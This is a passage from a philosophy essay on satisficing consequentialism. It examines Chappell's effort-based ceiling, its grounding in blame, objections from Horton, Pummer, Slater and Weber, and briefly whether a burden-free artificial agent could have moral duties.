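Chappell tests his theory on a case in which saving more people would greatly reduce the agent's welfare but take no effort. Adam can save either his best friend or five strangers. He has taken a pill that suppresses his emotions and attachments, and he concludes that it would be morally better to save the strangers. He feels no reluctance to do so, but he knows that the pill will soon wear off and that he will be devastated for the rest of his life if his friend dies.

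Suppose that each life is worth 1,000 units and that Adam's grief would be a loss of 600. Saving the five strangers is then worth 5,000 − 600 = 4,400, compared with 1,000 for saving his friend. Without the pill, saving the strangers might take 50 units of effort, so with an effort ceiling of 10 he may save his friend instead. With the pill, it takes no effort, so he must save the strangers. His grief is the same in both cases, so a cost ceiling of 300 would allow him to save his friend with or without the pill.

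Chappell is inclined to accept that Adam must let his friend die. If impartial morality is correct and Adam saved his friend instead, the five strangers could reasonably complain that he was neglecting their interests. He could not plead human weakness, because the pill has removed it, so he would be making a cold decision to count their lives for less.

Chappell expects that most people who reject this verdict also reject the assumption that saving the five is morally ideal. They can give more value to the outcome in which Adam saves his friend, and Willpower Satisficing will then imply that he should save her.

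Some people think that saving the five is morally ideal but that Adam may save his friend instead. Changing the value of the outcomes does not capture this view, because it would make saving his friend a duty, whereas they think he may do either. Lazar takes a similar view of the father who could save fifty strangers only by diverting a trolley towards his son.

Chappell offers them the hybrid view, although he does not favour it himself. With k set to 0.25 and a combined ceiling of 20, the burden of saving the strangers is 0 + 0.25 × 600 = 150. This exceeds the ceiling, so Adam may save his friend. On the same figures, the sleepwalker must still leave her donation in place. Someone who holds the hybrid view can therefore agree with Chappell about the accidental donation without accepting his verdict on Adam.

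The case for adding cost is stronger if Adam has not yet taken the pill but has it in his pocket and could easily swallow it. Willpower Satisficing then appears to require him to take it and save the strangers, because he can bring about the better outcome with very little effort. Chappell could say that swallowing the pill would be hard for someone who knew what he would do next. But if Adam found it easy, the theory would not exempt him, however much he stood to lose.

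A hybrid theory would protect Adam, but Sobel's objection would apply again. If Adam may save his friend because of the grief he would otherwise suffer, the theory's defenders would have to explain why a loss of 600 to him can outweigh the much larger loss to the strangers.

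## Where the effort ceiling comes from

The effort ceiling, X, has so far been a number stipulated in examples. Murphy worries that there is no principled way to set such a limit, and this worry applies to willpower as much as to welfare. Chappell answers it by deriving X from a theory of blame.

### From blame to a ceiling

Consequentialists have often judged blame by its results. Chappell separates the feeling of blame from the act of expressing it. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell imagines a trickster demon who rewards us for condemning people who have acted perfectly. Condemning them would be useful, but they would not deserve it. A consequentialist about action can therefore accept an independent account of when blame is fitting, just as she can accept an epistemologist's account of when a belief fits the evidence.

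Chappell borrows a "quality of will" account, which goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson and holds that blame is fitting when an act shows too little moral concern. Strawson, as quoted by Gunnemyr and Touborg, described resentment and similar attitudes as reactions to other people's "good or ill will or indifference or lack of concern". Resenting a stranger who treads on your foot makes sense if he saw it and couldn't be bothered to step around it, but would be a mistake if he tripped.

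For a consequentialist, Chappell suggests, moral concern has two parts: how much someone values other people's welfare, and how much mental effort she will put into promoting it. She can fall short through selfishness or through laziness, and he assumes that enough effort could make up for either. The ceiling is the effort that would close the gap:

X = the most willpower this agent must be willing to spend on the general good, at this time, to count as adequately concerned

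Given X, the permissible acts under Willpower Satisficing are those that a well-informed person with adequate concern might choose, whatever the agent's actual motive. Someone who rescues a child only to impress onlookers acts permissibly, although her motive may deserve blame.

### The selfish person who becomes kinder

Chappell gives the example of a selfish person who must make a great effort to treat others decently. Later he becomes more caring. He is still a little weak-willed, but treating others decently now takes only a quarter of the willpower it used to, so his effort ceiling falls to a quarter of its old value.

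Chappell gives no figures, but in a simple version we could add a person's care for others to the effort he is willing to make, and count a total of 50 as adequate concern.

| | Care for others | Ceiling (X) | Effort for a modest gift | Effort for a large gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While selfish | 10 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| After becoming kinder | 40 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

If these gifts are his only ways of doing good, he must make at least the modest one at both times, and the large one is always optional. Only the effort he has to make has changed. On Chappell's definition, the selfishness that makes the gift hard also raises the ceiling. If the ceiling had stayed at 10, his selfishness would have excused him from giving anything, because even the modest gift would have taken 40 while he was selfish.

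The source of a difficulty matters as well as its size. Chappell says mental illness, an ingrained norm or an ordinary foible can each make an act too hard to require, so long as the difficulty doesn't reveal a poor quality of will. Suppose a depressed woman and a callous man would each need 40 units of effort to phone a grieving friend. Her ceiling might be 10 units and his 40, in which case only he is required to call.

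That seems right, but laziness is harder to classify. Chappell wants to allow for ordinary weakness of will, yet he also counts strength of will as part of moral concern. So some weakness must be tolerable, and any more than that must be a fault. We can't find that limit by measuring how hard someone finds an act.

Becoming kinder can also increase what a person has to do. If the large gift took the reformed man only 9 units of effort, it would fall under his ceiling of 10 and he would have to make it. Chappell does not think this is too demanding for generous people, because they would only be following their own impulses. If someone replies that such people ought to look after themselves more, he regards that as an objection to impartial morality itself, one that no version of satisficing could answer.

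### People who want to do harm

Suppose a man longs to pop a child's soap bubble just to spoil it, and would need 30 units of effort to hold back. If his effort ceiling were 10, he would be permitted to pop it, because holding back would take more effort than morality could require of him. Chappell replies that nobody with adequate concern for others treats harming them as worthwhile in itself. The man's ceiling must therefore be at least 30, so he is required to hold back.

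Now suppose that a charity collector asks for donations to an extremely effective project that is about to close. The man could bring himself to donate only if he stopped fighting the urge to pop the bubble. Chappell accepts that the man may then pop it, because giving in to the urge allows him to do much more good. It still reflects badly on the man that he could not both donate and resist the urge.

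The reply is less decisive for an innocent impulse that happens to cause slight harm, such as a nearly irresistible urge to hum in a quiet carriage. Chappell suggests asking whether the person humming would resent the same behaviour from someone with an equally strong urge. If not, giving in may be compatible with adequate concern. He is content with that result but says his theory does not depend on it.

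Using blame to set the ceiling also helps with Mulgan's trolley case. Suppose that throwing the heavy sandbag is slightly harder for Mary than shooting Bob. Slater, who rejects the theory on other grounds, grants that we would blame her for refusing that small extra effort. X is then high enough to require her to throw the heavy sandbag.

### Killing one to save five

In the case Chappell calls Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Bridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. Either intervention saves five people and kills one, but most of us would find pushing much harder.

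Suppose the ceiling is 20 units of effort, diverting the trolley takes 15, and pushing the person takes 50. Diverting the trolley is then a duty, while pushing is supererogatory. An impartial consequentialist may find it strange that two acts with the same outcome differ in moral status. Many other people will find it even stranger that pushing someone to his death could count as going beyond the call of duty.

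Chappell accepts the result. In his view, the difficulty of pushing can excuse someone from doing it, though a false belief that pushing is wrong does not. Convinced utilitarians would probably feel the same horror, and he imagines one who admits that pushing would be best but cannot go through with it.

That defence explains why a reluctant person may hold back, but it is much harder to accept for someone who feels no reluctance. If pushing took him only 5 units of effort, he would have a duty to push, while an ordinary person beside him would not. A consequentialist can reply that both have most reason to push and only the ordinary person has an excuse for not pushing. But anyone who thinks horror at killing is a sign of good character will dislike a theory that gives someone a duty to kill because he lacks that horror.

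Chappell also uses blame to answer Kagan's objection that if we may keep $10,000 instead of saving a stranger, we may also kill an uncle for $10,000. He appeals to salience, or how vividly someone perceives a need. People die every day without our noticing, whereas a killer is normally well aware of the victim. Vivid needs should activate whatever altruism a person has, so ignoring them is stronger evidence of having very little than ignoring less vivid ones. Killing for gain therefore usually shows less concern than failing to donate, even if killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

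Chappell's account also explains why walking past a drowning child seems almost as bad as killing one. But it makes the difference between killing and letting die depend on what the killer notices. A man who has a distant stranger killed for money, and never pictures the victim, may be no more aware of that death than of the deaths he could prevent by donating. Most people would not think his lack of awareness made the killing any more acceptable. Chappell claims only that killing is typically more blameworthy, so the case does not refute him, but it shows that his account does not cover every killing that the ordinary prohibition does.

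### Marathons and musical instruments

Chappell thinks the most serious objection to his theory concerns personal projects. Suppose someone's ceiling is 10 units of effort, and she has already done all the good she can with them this week. She would like to spend another 15 units training for a marathon. If she could do more good by spending those 15 units on volunteering, the efficiency condition forbids the training. It still permits her to lie on the sofa, because that takes no further effort.

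The problem also arises in Chappell's own example of the lazy man. If he finds the willpower to go to the gym even though he was permitted to stay home, he probably acts wrongly, because the same willpower could have done more good for someone else.

Chappell offers a reply that he calls promising but not decisive. In any one week, volunteering may be no harder than training. But a lifelong policy of putting effort only into moral goals would be very hard, and giving up the marathon may be a first step towards that policy. The constant constraint may wear down even people who never think in terms of policies.

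However, his rule assesses acts, and skipping one training session does not commit anyone to a joyless life. A simpler reply may help. Volunteering instead of training means resisting something she loves, so it may take 25 units of effort when the training takes 15. The training would then be permissible unless she could do more good in some other way with 15 units or less. But a person with a bank account and an internet connection can usually do that by donating online.

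Chappell accepts that anyone who would find it just as easy to direct all her effort towards moral goals ought to do so, since other people's lives matter more than her hobbies. This position, which a maximizer could also hold, is uncomfortable for a theory designed to make morality less demanding, because most people want protection for their projects at least as much as for their rest.

### Whether blame depends on wrongness

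Chappell's account is circular if we blame people because they have done something wrong, which is a natural view. On the account, adequate concern determines X, and X determines which acts are wrong. But if blame depends on wrongness, we would have to know which acts are wrong before we could say how much concern was adequate.

Chappell thinks the reverse, that wrongness depends on facts about when blame is fitting. One advantage of this view is that it explains why there should be a line between permissible and wrong acts at all. Outcomes only get gradually better or worse, but there is a clear difference between blaming someone slightly and not blaming her. He also finds blame easier to understand than a basic property of wrongness, which Derek Parfit tried to express with the phrase "mustn't-be-done". Chappell regards neither argument as conclusive.

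Other philosophers also explain wrongness in terms of blame. In a doctoral thesis, Mason (2023) argues that an act is wrong if and only if it violates standards that the agent would be blameworthy for violating without a moral excuse. So if difficulty is only an excuse, as Cohen allowed it might be, an act can be wrong on this view even though nobody should blame the person who found the alternative too hard. For Chappell to count such an act as permissible, difficulty must affect whether the act shows inadequate concern in the first place. A charge of circularity does not defeat his account, but explaining wrongness in terms of blame does not by itself give him an effort ceiling.

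### Whether "adequate concern" finds the line

Chappell assumes that a theory of blame can specify how much concern is adequate, but he doesn't specify it himself. His proposal still implies that malice never lowers the demand, that selfish people have to try harder, and that ignoring a vivid need is worse than ignoring a remote one. But suppose two people disagree about whether someone may spend $100 on new shoes when the money could save a life. One thinks that buying them shows too little concern for the person who will die, and the other does not. Defining X by adequate concern clarifies what they disagree about but doesn't give them a way to settle it.

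He also accepts that we may have reason to revise the account of adequate concern if it sets an effort ceiling that seems clearly too high or too low. This is a respectable way to develop a theory, but it weakens the claim that the ceiling comes from an independent source.

Weber also ties moral permissibility to blame, but his judgements about the bouquet and the train led him to replace the ceiling with a ratio. Two philosophers can therefore start from blame and disagree about whether the rule should be a ceiling or a ratio.

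Chappell could answer that X varies with the stakes. Refusing to leave a comfortable chair for the sake of a small pleasure shows no serious lack of concern, so the ceiling there is close to zero, while in the tracks case it is enormous. Weber suspects that Chappell's definition rules this out, but that reading seems too strict, since Chappell relates adequate concern to the agent's specific circumstances. However, if we can set X only after deciding in each situation how much effort the good at stake is worth, the ceiling doesn't help us make that decision.

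### Three questions about one choice

Chappell's later work makes the line between right and wrong less important. He calls his position deontic pluralism, the view that words such as "right" and "ought" have several legitimate meanings. Scalar consequentialists hold that acts are only better or worse, with no such line. Chappell thinks they are correct about how strong our reasons are, maximizers about what we have most reason to do, and satisficers about what we are obliged to do.

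Alastair Norcross, a scalar consequentialist, objects that a line between right and wrong would create extra reasons to cross it. Suppose Joe could give another $500 to an effective charity, or Jane could give another $499 and so meet her obligations. Norcross argues that a consequentialist should prefer Joe's gift because it does more good, and should not care that Jane's would take her over a line. Chappell agrees that Joe's gift is preferable, but he thinks crossing the line affects whether Jane deserves blame, and that it can do so without giving anyone a further reason to want her gift.

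He rejects the maximizer's view that we are obligated to do what is best, because falling slightly short does not usually warrant guilt or blame. It would be bizarre to be outraged by the loss of a penny in a perfect world. His blog post *The Aim(s) of Practical Deliberation* (2019) describes two uses for a lower standard. First, we hold other people to account when they fall below minimal decency, but usually think it is none of our business exactly how much they give to charity. Second, since we will often fail to do our best, it helps to have a standard below which we refuse to sink. He thinks no further standard between minimal decency and the best act dictates how high to aim.

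Chappell continues to defend the role of blame in *Consequentialism: Core and Expansion* (2024), which presents what he calls Fitting Consequentialism, on which blameworthiness involves more than whether expressing blame would do good. He has become more sceptical, however, about ordinary judgements of wrongness. *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* (2026) argues that our intuitions about which acts are "wrong" may not track anything of fundamental moral importance, and that we should ask what is worth caring about instead. He is arguing against the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. But the effort ceiling also draws support from intuitions about what morality may require, so a critic could ask why those intuitions deserve more trust.

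The philosopher Amod Lele thinks Chappell now undervalues the line. Chappell had written that people would do well to devote at least a tenth of their efforts or resources to doing as much good as possible, and that whether this was obligatory "doesn't much interest me". He also warned that dwelling on what is permissible encourages moral laxity. Lele replies, in *In Defence of Moral Laxity* (2024), that people surrounded by charities, employers and relatives who always want more need to be able to tell themselves they have done enough. They can turn to art, family or meditation with a clear conscience once they have met their obligations.

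Deontic pluralism can give Lele part of what he wants, since someone who meets the standard of minimal decency deserves no blame for stopping there. But the efficiency condition still applies to anything she does next that takes more willpower than X. As the marathon example shows, she may stop and rest, but she may not put that much effort into a painting if the same effort could do more good elsewhere.

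## What is required of those who do more than they must

A satisficer has to explain both when an agent may stop and what the agent owes other people if she carries on. The standard test is a case that Joe Horton published in 2017. A collapsing building is about to crush two children. A bystander can either do nothing or let the building crush her arms, which would allow her to save one child or both. Most people think she may do nothing, because losing both arms is a terrible sacrifice. But if she is going to lose her arms anyway, it seems wrong to save only one child.

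Slater applies two versions of effort-based satisficing to the case. In the simpler one, the agent may do anything that achieves at least as much good as she could do with the most effort morality can require of her. The bystander may do nothing, so morality can require no effort from her here, and without effort she saves nobody. Saving one child is better than that, so the simple rule lets her save one and leave the other. The second version rules this out by adding an efficiency condition. If she exerts more effort than morality can require, she must do the most good she can with that effort.

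| Option | Children saved | Effort | Simple rule | With the efficiency condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | permissible | permissible |
| Save one | 1 | 50 | permissible | wrong |
| Save both | 2 | 50 | permissible | permissible |

The last column matches what most people think about the case, but its verdicts are strange together. The bystander is allowed to let both children die but not to save just one.

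### Saving one child or neither

Suppose the bystander dislikes one of the children. She would give up her arms to save the other child, but she is not going to save both. Horton accepts the principle that we ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. It seems to follow that she ought to let both children die, but he thinks no good moral view would discourage her from saving a child.

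His solution is to deny that she may do nothing. Only a person who is unwilling to make the sacrifice at all may save neither child. Someone who is willing to lose her arms for one child cannot use that loss to justify saving neither. Because she is willing, she must save both, and if she won't do that, she should do the next best thing and save one.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties for Horton's view. First, everyone who makes a sacrifice for others was willing to make it, so the view implies that none of them was free to refuse and that no such sacrifice has ever been supererogatory. Horton knows this and thinks that the willingness itself could go beyond duty. Second, someone who is torn might be willing to give up her arms but also, because she loves them so much, willing to keep them. Horton's view implies that she acts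 wrongly if she keeps them, while a person who never intended to help does nothing wrong, and it would be odd for morality to require less of the ungenerous person.

Pummer rejects the principle instead, using a more extreme case. An agent can press a button that saves a hundred children, or another that saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will drop her into a pit of red-hot coals, where she will die in agony. Surely she may refuse to press either. It also seems wrong to press the first button, since the second saves the foot at no further sacrifice. Horton's principle then implies that if she is not going to save the foot, she ought to let the hundred children die, which is absurd.

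Pummer proposes conditional permissions in place of the principle. The bystander ought to save both children or neither. If she is not going to save both, she may save one or neither. Saving only one is still not permissible outright, just as a gentle murder is still wrong even though someone determined to commit murder ought to do it gently. If there are three children in the building, she ought to save all three or none. If she won't save all three, she may save two or none, but not one.

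A satisficer can adopt this answer by removing the option the agent refuses to take and applying Constrained Maximizing to the rest. Once saving both is removed, saving one is the most good the bystander can do by giving up her arms, though she may still keep her arms instead. Pummer warns against treating an option that someone refuses as if she did not have it, because passing over a possible rescue can be disrespectful to the child. This objection matters less to a consequentialist who judges acts only by their outcomes and burdens.

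### Whether a wrong act can be better than a permissible one

On this account, saving one child is wrong and doing nothing is permissible, although saving one is better. Benjamin Ferguson and Sebastian Köhler have argued that accepting such combinations has a high theoretical price. They defend the principle that permissible acts are always morally better than the impermissible alternatives, and Faraci (2025), in *Better but Wrong*, examines the two premises behind it:

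- One act is at least as good as another, morally, if and only if the moral reasons for it are at least as strong.
- If an act is permissible, so is any alternative that has moral reasons at least as strong in its favour.

If both are true, no alternative that is better than a permissible act can be wrong.

Ferguson and Köhler's example is a rescuer who rows out in a storm to two drowning swimmers and brings back only one. Faraci points out that the rescuer makes two choices, first whether to row out and then whether to pull in the second swimmer. The principle compares only the options within a single choice, so the example does not conflict with it. He therefore replaces the rower with a robotic boat. Someone on the beach can stay there, or she can get in and press one of two buttons, "Both" or "One". The boat is equally likely to capsize and drown her whichever button she presses. Most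 people would say that she may stay on the beach but may not press "One". Yet if "One" were the only button, pressing it would surely be better than staying, so this example does conflict with the principle.

Faraci thinks the argument fails at its second premise, which assumes that all of an agent's options can be placed on a single scale of moral support, with a cutoff somewhere along it. He describes a simple model in which reasons rank the options, and some reasons also give the agent a prerogative to take an option that ranks low. The danger to her life gives her a prerogative to stay on the beach, but not to press "One" instead of "Both", because the danger is the same whichever she presses. Constrained Maximizing already has this structure, since it ranks acts by utility and exempts the agent from burdens above the ceiling.

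He does not conclude that the principle is false. The conflict arises only if some acts are supererogatory, and he suspects that people may believe in such acts because it is more comfortable to think that doing less than the best is still right than to think that it is wrong but reasonable.

Tucker, in *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, keeps the principle and changes the ranking. Saving one child is better than doing nothing if those are the bystander's only options, but worse if she can also save both. Tucker's main argument is that morality is supposed to guide us, and it could not do so coherently if it forbade an act while recommending it over a permissible one. On his view, a permissible act always ranks above a wrong one, and reasons that make one act more commendable than another affect the ranking only when both acts are permissible or both are wrong.

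This is hard for a consequentialist to accept, because one surviving child is a better outcome than none, whatever else the bystander could have done. The consequentialist would have to give "morally better" a meaning that does not depend on outcomes, or adopt Chappell's separation of reasons from blame. On the second approach, the bystander has more reason to save one child than to do nothing. But leaving the second child to die when saving him would require no further sacrifice may show less concern than doing nothing to protect her own arms, so she may be more blameworthy for saving only one child than for saving neither.

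### When the efficiency condition seems too strict

The efficiency condition also applies to trivial choices, where it is harder to accept than when a child's life is at stake. Slater objected in 2020 that it makes plainly acceptable behaviour wrong. Suppose a man has no obligation to do anything for Mother's Day but takes his mother to his favourite restaurant. Going to hers would have taken the same effort and made them slightly happier in total. The efficiency condition implies that he acts wrongly, although he would not have done so if he had left her at home.

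Slater later added a version that affects only the agent. Someone who could stay on the couch walks to a drinks machine instead. If she knowingly buys lemonade when a cola at the same price would have made her happier, she acts wrongly. J. O. Urmson called this sort of implication "preposterous".

The objection extends to generous donors. Horton and Pummer both argue that it is often wrong to give to a charity that does much less good than another, even if giving nothing would be permissible. But Weber describes a donor who gives all her savings to fund research into an illness that her mother spent a career trying to eradicate, when a hunger charity would have done slightly more good with the money. It would be very harsh to tell her that she acted wrongly, since it would have been permissible to keep the money.

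A satisficer could reply that these are minor wrongs that do not deserve criticism. Slater allows this reply and agrees that the theory would still be less demanding than maximizing. The reply is less useful to Chappell than it looks, because he ties wrongness to blame. If nobody should blame the man for his choice of restaurant, it is hard to see in what sense he acted wrongly.

A more promising reply is to deny that the options take equal effort. If the man prefers his own restaurant, taking his mother to hers probably requires slightly more willpower, in which case he may do either. The donor's attachment to the research charity has the same effect. This reply doesn't work for the lemonade, unless buying the cola was harder for some reason, but a defender could accept an odd verdict about such a trivial choice.

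The reply permits too much. Weber imagines a burning building in which saving anyone is more than morality can require. A rescuer saves two people and leaves a third, whom she doesn't particularly like. If her dislike makes the third rescue even slightly harder, she has done the most good possible at her level of effort, so the efficiency condition doesn't forbid her choice. The condition therefore seems too strict about charities if we treat nearly equal efforts as equal, but it permits leaving someone to die over a mild dislike if we measure effort finely.

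### A little more effort

Slater's second objection, from 2023, is that the efficiency condition is too lax, and it includes a method for constructing counterexamples. In one, an agent can do nothing, which takes no effort and does no good, exert 5 units of effort to do 10 units of good, or exert slightly more effort, say 6 units, to do 10,000 units of good. If morality requires no effort from her, all three options are permissible. The second satisfies the efficiency condition because the condition compares it only with acts that take 5 units of effort or less.

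Chappell lets the effort ceiling vary so that nobody may do just a little good when slightly more effort would achieve a huge amount. But no value of the ceiling implies what we want to say here, that the agent may do nothing or do the 10,000 units of good but may not choose the option in between.

| Effort ceiling | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | nothing, 10 units of good or 10,000 |
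| At least 5 but below 6 | 10 units of good or 10,000 |
| 6 or more | 10,000 units of good only |

A high ceiling forbids the agent to choose the middle option, but it also forbids her to do nothing. Ruling out inaction is acceptable in Mulgan's trolley case, because the agent, Mary, has no excuse for doing nothing.

The rule is not acceptable when any intervention would be a terrible sacrifice. Slater changes Horton's case so that the second child has a cold. The bystander knows that she would catch it if she saved both children, which makes saving both very slightly harder. She may still refuse to lose her arms. But if she does give them up, the rule now lets her avoid a cold by leaving the second child to die.

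The middle option can also be a killing. In Weber's version, a trolley is rushing towards a group of people, and the agent has one leg in a bear trap and can free herself only by losing it. She could then hobble in pain to a nearby bridge and push a heavy man onto the track, or go a little further to another bridge and push a sandbag. If the extra distance makes using the sandbag more burdensome, Constrained Maximizing permits her to push the man.

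A consequentialist might object that these examples rely on a horror of killing that she does not share. Slater replies that satisficers also relied on common intuitions when they objected that maximizing is too demanding, so they cannot dismiss intuitions here. Besides, the example of the child with the cold does not involve killing. I don't see how Chappell could accept the verdict in that case, because it conflicts with his own statement about slightly more effort. An effort ceiling combined with an exact efficiency condition therefore needs some repair.

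### Comparing acts of similar effort

One repair makes the efficiency condition less exact by requiring an agent who goes above the ceiling to do the most good she can at roughly the level of effort she is making. Catching a cold barely adds to the burden of losing both arms, so the bystander must save both children or neither. This also fits how we judge people, since nobody can detect tiny differences in willpower, even in themselves.

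In Slater's counterexample, a donor finds it about equally hard to give any amount from £50 to £99, but noticeably harder to give £100. A gift of £50 saves one child, each further pound up to £99 adds a tiny benefit (such as toys for that child), and £100 saves two children. The repaired rule forbids her from giving £50, because £99 would do slightly more good and feel no harder. If she has to check only once, she may stop at £99, although one more pound would save a second child.

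She could avoid this by checking again from £99. Giving £100 is only slightly harder, so she must give at least that. But then she must compare £100 with slightly larger gifts, then those with still larger ones. Each step is small and does more good, so she may have to continue until she has given away nearly everything.

The repair fails either way. Checking once allows the kind of choice that Chappell wanted to rule out, and checking repeatedly brings back the demands that satisficing was meant to reduce. Even if a defender described the £99 gift as bad but not forbidden, her rule would still direct someone who had planned to give £50 towards a bad act. The first objection also remains, because the two restaurants take similar effort and the man must still choose the better one.

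### Forbidding only significantly worse acts

The next revision addresses the restaurant case. Above the ceiling, an agent need not do the best she can at roughly her level of effort, as long as no similar act would be significantly better. The man may take his mother to either restaurant, and the donor may give to the research charity. This revision still needs a standard for what counts as significant.

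If a "significant" difference means a large proportion of the good at stake, then whether the agent may kill Bob depends on how many people are on the trolley. With ten passengers, killing Bob instead of using the sandbag wastes a tenth of the lives the agent could have saved, but with a thousand it wastes only a thousandth. With enough passengers, the difference is no longer significant, and the agent may kill Bob rather than make a little more effort. I think this is a decisive objection, because Bob's death is just as unnecessary however many people are on board.

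We could instead count one life as significant whatever the total. But then, after a natural disaster, someone who has already donated part of her salary may be able to save another life with a few more dollars that she would hardly miss. She must give them, and the same is true each time a few more dollars would save another life. A person who does only the minimum is free to stop there, because the new condition applies only above the ceiling. Slater calls this "the worst of both worlds".

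This second problem is not limited to one repair. If saving one more life always counts as a huge amount of good, Chappell's remark about slightly more effort already implies that a donor is not permitted to stop partway through a long series of cheap rescues. He can allow her to stop if he takes "huge" to mean huge compared with the good she has already done, but then the large trolley case is a problem for his view.

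### A ratio of extra good to extra effort

Slater thinks it more promising to define "significantly better" as a high enough ratio of extra good to extra effort. Weber replies to both of Slater's objections with his own ratio rule, which has no separate ceiling.

The ratio gives the right answer about the child with the cold. Suppose that each life is worth 1,000 units, that the bystander's arms are worth 600 to her, and that saving one child takes 50 units of effort and saving both takes 51.

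| Change of option | Extra good | Extra effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From doing nothing to saving one | 400 | 50 | 8 |
| From doing nothing to saving both | 1,400 | 51 | about 27 |
| From saving one to saving both | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With a threshold of 200, she may do nothing or save both, but not save only one. No effort ceiling could produce this combination. Likewise, the agent in the bear trap may not push the man, because a little more pain would save a life.

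Whether she may keep her arms now depends on the threshold, and Weber doesn't propose a value for it. If it were 20, his rule would require her to save both children. In Slater's version, the ceiling would still let her keep her arms, but a satisficer would then have to justify both a ceiling and a ratio.

The ratio also weakens the first objection. If taking his mother to her favourite restaurant would require 1 more unit of effort and add 2 units of happiness, the man may choose his own favourite instead. If the two trips took the same effort, Weber's rule would still forbid the worse one. Weber accepts this but suggests that anyone who disagrees could change that part of the rule.

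Repeated donations are as much of a problem for a constant ratio as for a constant multiplier. Ulla Wessels suggested a bulk discount, which would raise the required ratio as the agent takes on more, much like a rising multiplier. Weber shows how to add this to his rule but thinks it unnecessary. Money is worth more to people the less of it they have, so each further gift is a greater loss to the donor and the ratio falls without any discount. For burdens measured in effort, he uses the example of hours of hard work. If the twenty-first hour takes more willpower than the first, the ratio again falls. If it takes the same, he sees no reason to treat it differently.

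That may still demand a great deal of people who can save lives with little sacrifice. A defender can accept these demands more easily than those of the previous repair, because they fall on everyone who could help and not just on those who have already given more than the minimum.

### The agent who hates Bob

Slater's objection to the ratio depends on an agent with unusual motives. A trolley is again heading for a cliff, and she can do nothing from where she stands. One path leads to a heavy sandbag and another to a gun she could use to shoot Bob. She would lose both legs on either path, so she is permitted to stay where she is. Most people would find the two paths equally hard, but this agent hates Bob and has always dreamed of shooting someone in such a situation, so going to the sandbag would take her vastly more willpower.

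Suppose there are ten passengers, each life is worth 1,000 units, and losing her legs is a loss of 700.

| Option | Total good compared with staying put | Effort for most people | Effort for this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot Bob | 8,300 | 50 | 50 |
| Push the sandbag | 9,300 | 50 | 150 |

Most people may not shoot Bob, because the sandbag does more good for the same effort. For the agent who hates him, the sandbag adds 1,000 units of good but takes 100 more units of effort, which is 10 units of good per unit of effort. This is below the threshold of 200, so her hatred makes it permissible for her to shoot him.

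Weber answers the bear-trap case but not this one. He does not commit to measuring burdens by effort, and his rule works better in this case if burdens are losses of welfare. The agent loses her legs either way, so the sandbag is worse for her only by whatever distress she feels at sparing Bob. Unless that distress is very great, the ratio will be high enough to forbid the shooting.

Someone who measures burden by effort could accept the verdict, arguing that only the size of a difficulty matters, whatever its source, or that the case is too bizarre for our intuitions to be reliable. Slater objects to both replies. Mulgan's original trolley case was just as bizarre, and philosophers still took it as a reason to abandon the older forms of satisficing. Chappell can't comfortably say that only the size of a difficulty matters, because he lets people give in to a malicious desire only when doing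 so frees them to achieve something even better, and shooting Bob does less good than using the sandbag.

He usually deals with malice by raising the effort ceiling until it covers the effort of overcoming the malice. Here the ceiling would have to be at least 150, which would require the agent to push the sandbag and lose her legs, although an ordinary person beside her would be permitted to do nothing. It would be strange if hating Bob gave her a duty to sacrifice her legs for the passengers.

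Slater briefly considers another repair, which is to count the effort a typical or ideal agent would need. A typical person does not long to kill Bob and could refrain with little effort, so the shooting is wrong. But Chappell's theory counts effort because moral demands fall on the will of the person who has to act. If we use a typical agent's effort instead, a depressed woman must phone her grieving friend whenever most people would find the call easy. This repair gives up too much of the theory to count as a defence of it.

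Chappell could make a narrower change by counting the agent's own effort but leaving out whatever part of it comes from malice. He already holds that a difficulty does not usually excuse someone if it reveals ill will. Without her hatred, pushing the sandbag would take 50 units of effort, the same as shooting Bob. She may then stay put or push the sandbag, but she may not shoot Bob. The depressed woman keeps her excuse, because her difficulty has nothing to do with malice. It may often be hard to tell how much of a person's reluctance comes from ill will, but Chappell's theory of blame already requires that judgement.

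Slater could respond by replacing the hatred with something innocent. Suppose the agent has a severe phobia of heights and the sandbag is on a high ledge. Her extra effort now reveals no ill will, so the ratio again permits her to shoot Bob. Most people would still say that she must not kill him, especially as she is free to do nothing. But a consequentialist has less reason to be embarrassed by this version, because without the sandbag she would have thought it better to shoot Bob than to let ten people die, and a maximizer would have called it a duty. Slater traces the problem to cases in which the second-best outcome involves a murder and the worst comes from doing nothing. Common sense forbids the murder and permits doing nothing, whereas a consequentialist ranks the murder above doing nothing, however she measures effort.

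## Whether an artificial agent bears any cost itself

The examples so far depend on what the agent would lose or have to overcome, such as her arms or her hatred of Bob. Software may have nothing comparable. If an artificial agent loses no welfare and needs no willpower whatever it does, every act open to it has a burden of zero.

Such an agent may not be able to have duties, but Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that it could. In her view, a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them, and none of this requires consciousness, the subjective feel of experience. For example, someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of that belief, without the belief feeling like anything.

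Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think current AI systems lack even basic agency because they pursue objectives that other people set. But they do not rule out a future system that has a limited form of moral agency without being conscious. They also think that only a conscious being can be a moral patient, meaning a being to whom others owe moral duties. On their view, such a system could therefore have moral duties to us even though we had none to it.

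Many philosophers reject this possibility. Semler cites critics who hold that deliberation or moral understanding requires conscious experience. If they are right, good-enough thresholds do not apply to the machine, and only the people who build and use it have duties.

### The rules with every burden set to zero

The earlier comparison of rules used options that produced 40, 55, 70 and 100 units of good. This example adds one that produces 99. Doing nothing produces 40, the fixed level n is 60, and no option burdens the agent.

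| Rule | What could excuse doing less than the best | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Maximizing | Every better act is above the ceiling and more burdensome | 100 |
| Willpower Satisficing | The same, with burden measured as effort | 100 |
| Scheffler's prerogative | The agent's loss times M is at least the gain to others | 100 |
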